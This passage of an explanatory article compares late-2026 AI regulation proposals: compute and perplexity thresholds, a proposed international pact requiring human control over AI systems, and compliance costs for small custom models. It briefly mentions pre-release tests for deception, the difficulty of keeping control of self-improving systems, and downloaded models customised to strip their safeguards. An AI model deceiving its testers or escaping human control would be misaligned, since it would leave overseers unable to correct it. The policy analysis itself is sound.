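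These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in Anthropic's framework and the state laws, because it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. But it does not predict which dangerous abilities will appear, so a law on biological risk would still need biology tests.

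### Hassabis and the Manchester Compact

Hassabis's stated policy position changed the least. He published no new plan, but endorsed a proposal that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Hassabis, who had been chief executive of Google DeepMind in July, was by then its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Burnham wanted governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

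- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Hassabis's July plan would help with the third guardrail, since the Standards Body would supply independent testing. The first guardrail goes further than his plan. His tests would look for deception shortly before a model's release, whereas the guardrail would require people to keep control of a system at every stage, including while it was helping to build another. The day before he endorsed the pact, Google DeepMind had attributed a large advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

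Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that kind of control. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments that took the principle literally might have to forbid such systems until there was proof. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", which leaves him room to support something milder. The institute planned to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

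### Sacks and the small custom models

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. He repeated the fixed-cost argument from July and added that a large laboratory can spread the cost of compliance over a single family of models, but the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

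It would be a strong objection to a rule that covered every model. If each assessment cost $50,000, a software company with 200 custom models would pay $10 million, while a developer with one large model would pay once. But Amodei wrote about frontier models, and the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt nearly all the businesses Sacks had in mind. Suppose a company adapts a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on a billion tokens of its own documents:

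6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 1/200,000 of the framework's threshold of 10²⁵. Even if regulators counted the computing that went into the original model, the framework would cover the company only if it also met the financial condition, and a company large enough to meet that condition could afford an assessment.

The objection is stronger against Altman's and Hassabis's plans. Hassabis's July threshold depends on benchmark scores, so it could cover a custom model based on a powerful open one, even if a small business made it. OpenAI has not said where its first limit would be, though a perplexity limit set near the frontier would not cover small models.

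VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have the opposite worry, because people can download small models and customise them in ways that remove most of the safeguards. The exemption that addresses Sacks's concern therefore leaves some dangerous models unchecked. A capability threshold for a few severe risks, such as biological weapons, would cover those models without burdening a business that customises a small model to sort invoices.

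### Whether the gap over Washington narrowed

All three men had moved towards restraining development itself, but they still disagreed about who should do it.

| | Stricter than the summer plan | Missing from the new proposal | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Assessments before training and internal use; a 60- to 90-day wait; power to block training | Agreement from the White House or Congress | The federal government, with states free to add rules |
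| Altman | Companies could not pass a capability limit without showing safeguards | The first limit, an inspector and a penalty | Companies, by agreement |
| Hassabis | Human control over all AI systems, not only a test before release | The July plan's thresholds, review period and pass mark | Governments, through an international pact |

Altman's position changed the most in substance. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, a developer could release a model after the government's testers had found it dangerous. By November, he and Brockman thought that a company without adequate safeguards should not go past the limit. His view of the government's role changed little, however. In July he had wanted a US-led forum to act as a check on the companies. The November memo leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but its immediate request is for an agreement among companies.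 Altman had suggested discussing perplexity under the White House accord, which also relies on voluntary promises.

Amodei had moved further in the other direction, asking for more federal power than he had in June. Hassabis had backed a process led from London, although the United States could join it and his Standards Body could carry out the American part.

Suppose a company is about to train a model that its staff do not expect to be able to monitor. Amodei would let the federal government forbid the training run. Under OpenAI's proposal, going ahead would break an agreement with the company's competitors, who might then break it too. Under the pact that Hassabis endorsed, the outcome would depend on what governments wrote into it in 2027 and whether the United States passed a law to carry it out.
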